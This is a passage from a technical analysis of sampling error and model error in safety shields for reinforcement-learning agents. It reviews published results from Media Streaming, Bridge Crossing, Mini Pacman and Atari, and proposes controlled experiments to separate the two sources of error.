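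The estimates may still have been useful, because they could usually distinguish a risk of 0.01 from one of 0.02, though not with the stated precision. If the model risk is 0.01, which is the whole risk budget in Mini Pacman, the risk estimated from 8,124 sampled paths has a standard deviation of 0.0011. This is about a tenth of the budget but more than twice the tolerance, which also has to cover model error.

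The model is unlikely to have met its accuracy condition either. The smallest environment, Media Streaming, has 20 states, two actions and at most three possible next states, and its shield looks five steps ahead. For these values, the visit formula from the discussion of model error requires more than 700 million visits to each state-action pair. At the measured speed of about 90 steps per second, visiting a single pair that often would take about three months.

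The same speed test shows that simulation was not worth its cost in these environments:

| Environment | Exact check of the learned model | 10,000 simulated paths |
|---|---|---|
| Media Streaming | 1,300 steps per second | 90 |
| Bridge Crossing | 1,000 | 80 |
| 15 × 15 grid | 525 | 60 |
| Mini Pacman | 250 | 27 |

Goodall and Belardinelli had both exact and statistical checks for the same learned model, but they published only a comparison of speed, in which exact checking was 9 to 14 times faster. Because exact checking has no sampling error, they could have measured the statistical check's sampling error by running both on the same actions and comparing the risks they computed.

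### The error in a measured safety rate

A safety rate from test episodes is itself a sampled estimate. If the true rate is 0.96 and the experiment has 1,000 independent episodes, the standard error is

√(0.96 · 0.04 / 1,000) ≈ 0.006

The exact mode's safety rate of 0.951 in Media Streaming corresponds to 49 failures in 1,000 episodes. If the true rate were equal to the target of 0.96, 49 or more failures would occur about 9% of the time. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from about 0.936 to 0.963, which includes the target. The published standard error of 0.009 is somewhat larger than the binomial one. It is the better one to use because it is based on differences between seeds, and episodes from the same run share a policy.

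Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the shortfall to empirical error, which is plausible, but the data fit a true rate of 0.95 just as well, and that rate would break the limit. The exact mode has neither model error nor sampling error in its checks, so a real shortfall would need another cause. One candidate is the budget rule that subtracts only the immediate risk, which can let the total exceed the limit. About 4,300 independent episodes would reduce the standard error to 0.003, enough to detect a gap of 0.009.

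The published safety rate for Bridge Crossing is 1.000 ± 0.000, but the true failure probability may still be above zero. If none of the 1,000 episodes failed, the one-sided 95% upper bound on that probability is 0.003. This bound is low enough to support the limit of 0.05 for that environment, but far too high to support a limit of one in a million.

The rate measured over the last 100 episodes gives little information about how many failures happened earlier in training, because the agent has collected most of its data by then. The totals for AMBS do include early training. A developer who trains in a simulator may only care about the final rate, but one who trains on a real robot also needs to know how many failures happened during training.

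### Studies that change one thing at a time

An experiment can provide evidence about model error if it keeps the other sources of failure fixed. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues came close to this when they tested a point-estimate shield. The shield checks its model exactly, so the learned model is the most likely cause of its failures when data are scarce.

In the gravity experiment by Brorholt and colleagues, a longer look-ahead prevented most of the failures that occurred with a six-step look-ahead. Someone who saw only the six-step result might have blamed the learned probabilities. Before blaming either the model or the sampling, an experimenter therefore has to rule out a short horizon, accumulated risk and a poor backup policy.

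### An experiment that would separate the errors

The most direct test uses a small environment with known transition probabilities. The shield learns a model from recorded steps without access to these probabilities. The experimenter then compares four versions of the shield's check, using either the true or the learned model and either exact computation or simulated paths.

The two-state chain shows what such a test would find. As before, the true 30-step risk is 0.086 and the limit is 0.05, so every pass is a mistake. The learned model comes from 1,000 visits, each sampled check uses 100 paths, and the shield compares its estimate directly with the limit. Calculation gives these probabilities of a wrong pass:

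| | Exact check | 100 simulated paths |
|---|---|---|
| True model | 0% | 13% |
| Learned model | 20% | 33% |

The top right cell shows the error from sampling alone, and the bottom left cell shows the error from the learned model alone. If the top left cell were not zero, the program would contain a mistake. With 10,000 paths instead of 100, the right-hand column changes to practically 0% and 20%, so more simulation removes all the wrong passes except those caused by the learned model.

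In a larger environment, the experimenter would freeze the task and backup policies, because otherwise each version of the shield would train a different agent, which would visit different states. The experimenter would then choose state-action pairs, including many with risks close to the limit. For each pair, exact computation gives p from the true model and p̂ from the learned one, and simulation gives p̃. The experimenter should report p̂ − p and p̃ − p̂ separately, and how often each is negative, because underestimates are the dangerous errors.

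A further round should then train the agent behind each version of the shield and repeat the comparison in the states the agent reaches. If the agent has learned to exploit errors in the model, p̂ will be too low more often in these states than in those on the original list.

The experiment also needs many independent data sets, because each one produces only one learned model. More episodes or paths do not replace them. If a misleading record has a probability of 0.2, as in the example, there is an 11% chance that ten seeds produce no misleading model and the experimenter sees no sign of the problem. Showing with 95% confidence that at most 1% of data sets lead to an excessive model error takes 299 data sets, none of which leads to such an error. This is practical in a grid world but not for agents that each take up to a day to train, as in the Seaquest tests.

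Nobody can compute p for world models, but experimenters can estimate it in an Atari emulator by saving the state of the game and the agent, then running the game many times from that point. The runs differ because the tests use sticky actions, which repeat the previous action with probability 0.25. Goodall and Belardinelli describe an earlier method, Bounded Prescience Shielding, that also used the emulator to look ahead, but searching all possible paths took a lot of computation even for five steps.

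With 1,000 runs of 30 steps each, an estimated risk of 0.1 has a standard error of just under 0.01. Testing 100 situations takes 3 million steps, less than a third of one training run in the 2023 experiments. For each situation, 100,000 paths in the world model would give p̂ almost exactly, and the usual 512 would give p̃. The long simulations should cover all 30 steps. Repeating them with 15 steps followed by the safety critics, as AMBS does, and comparing the two results would then show how much error the critics add.
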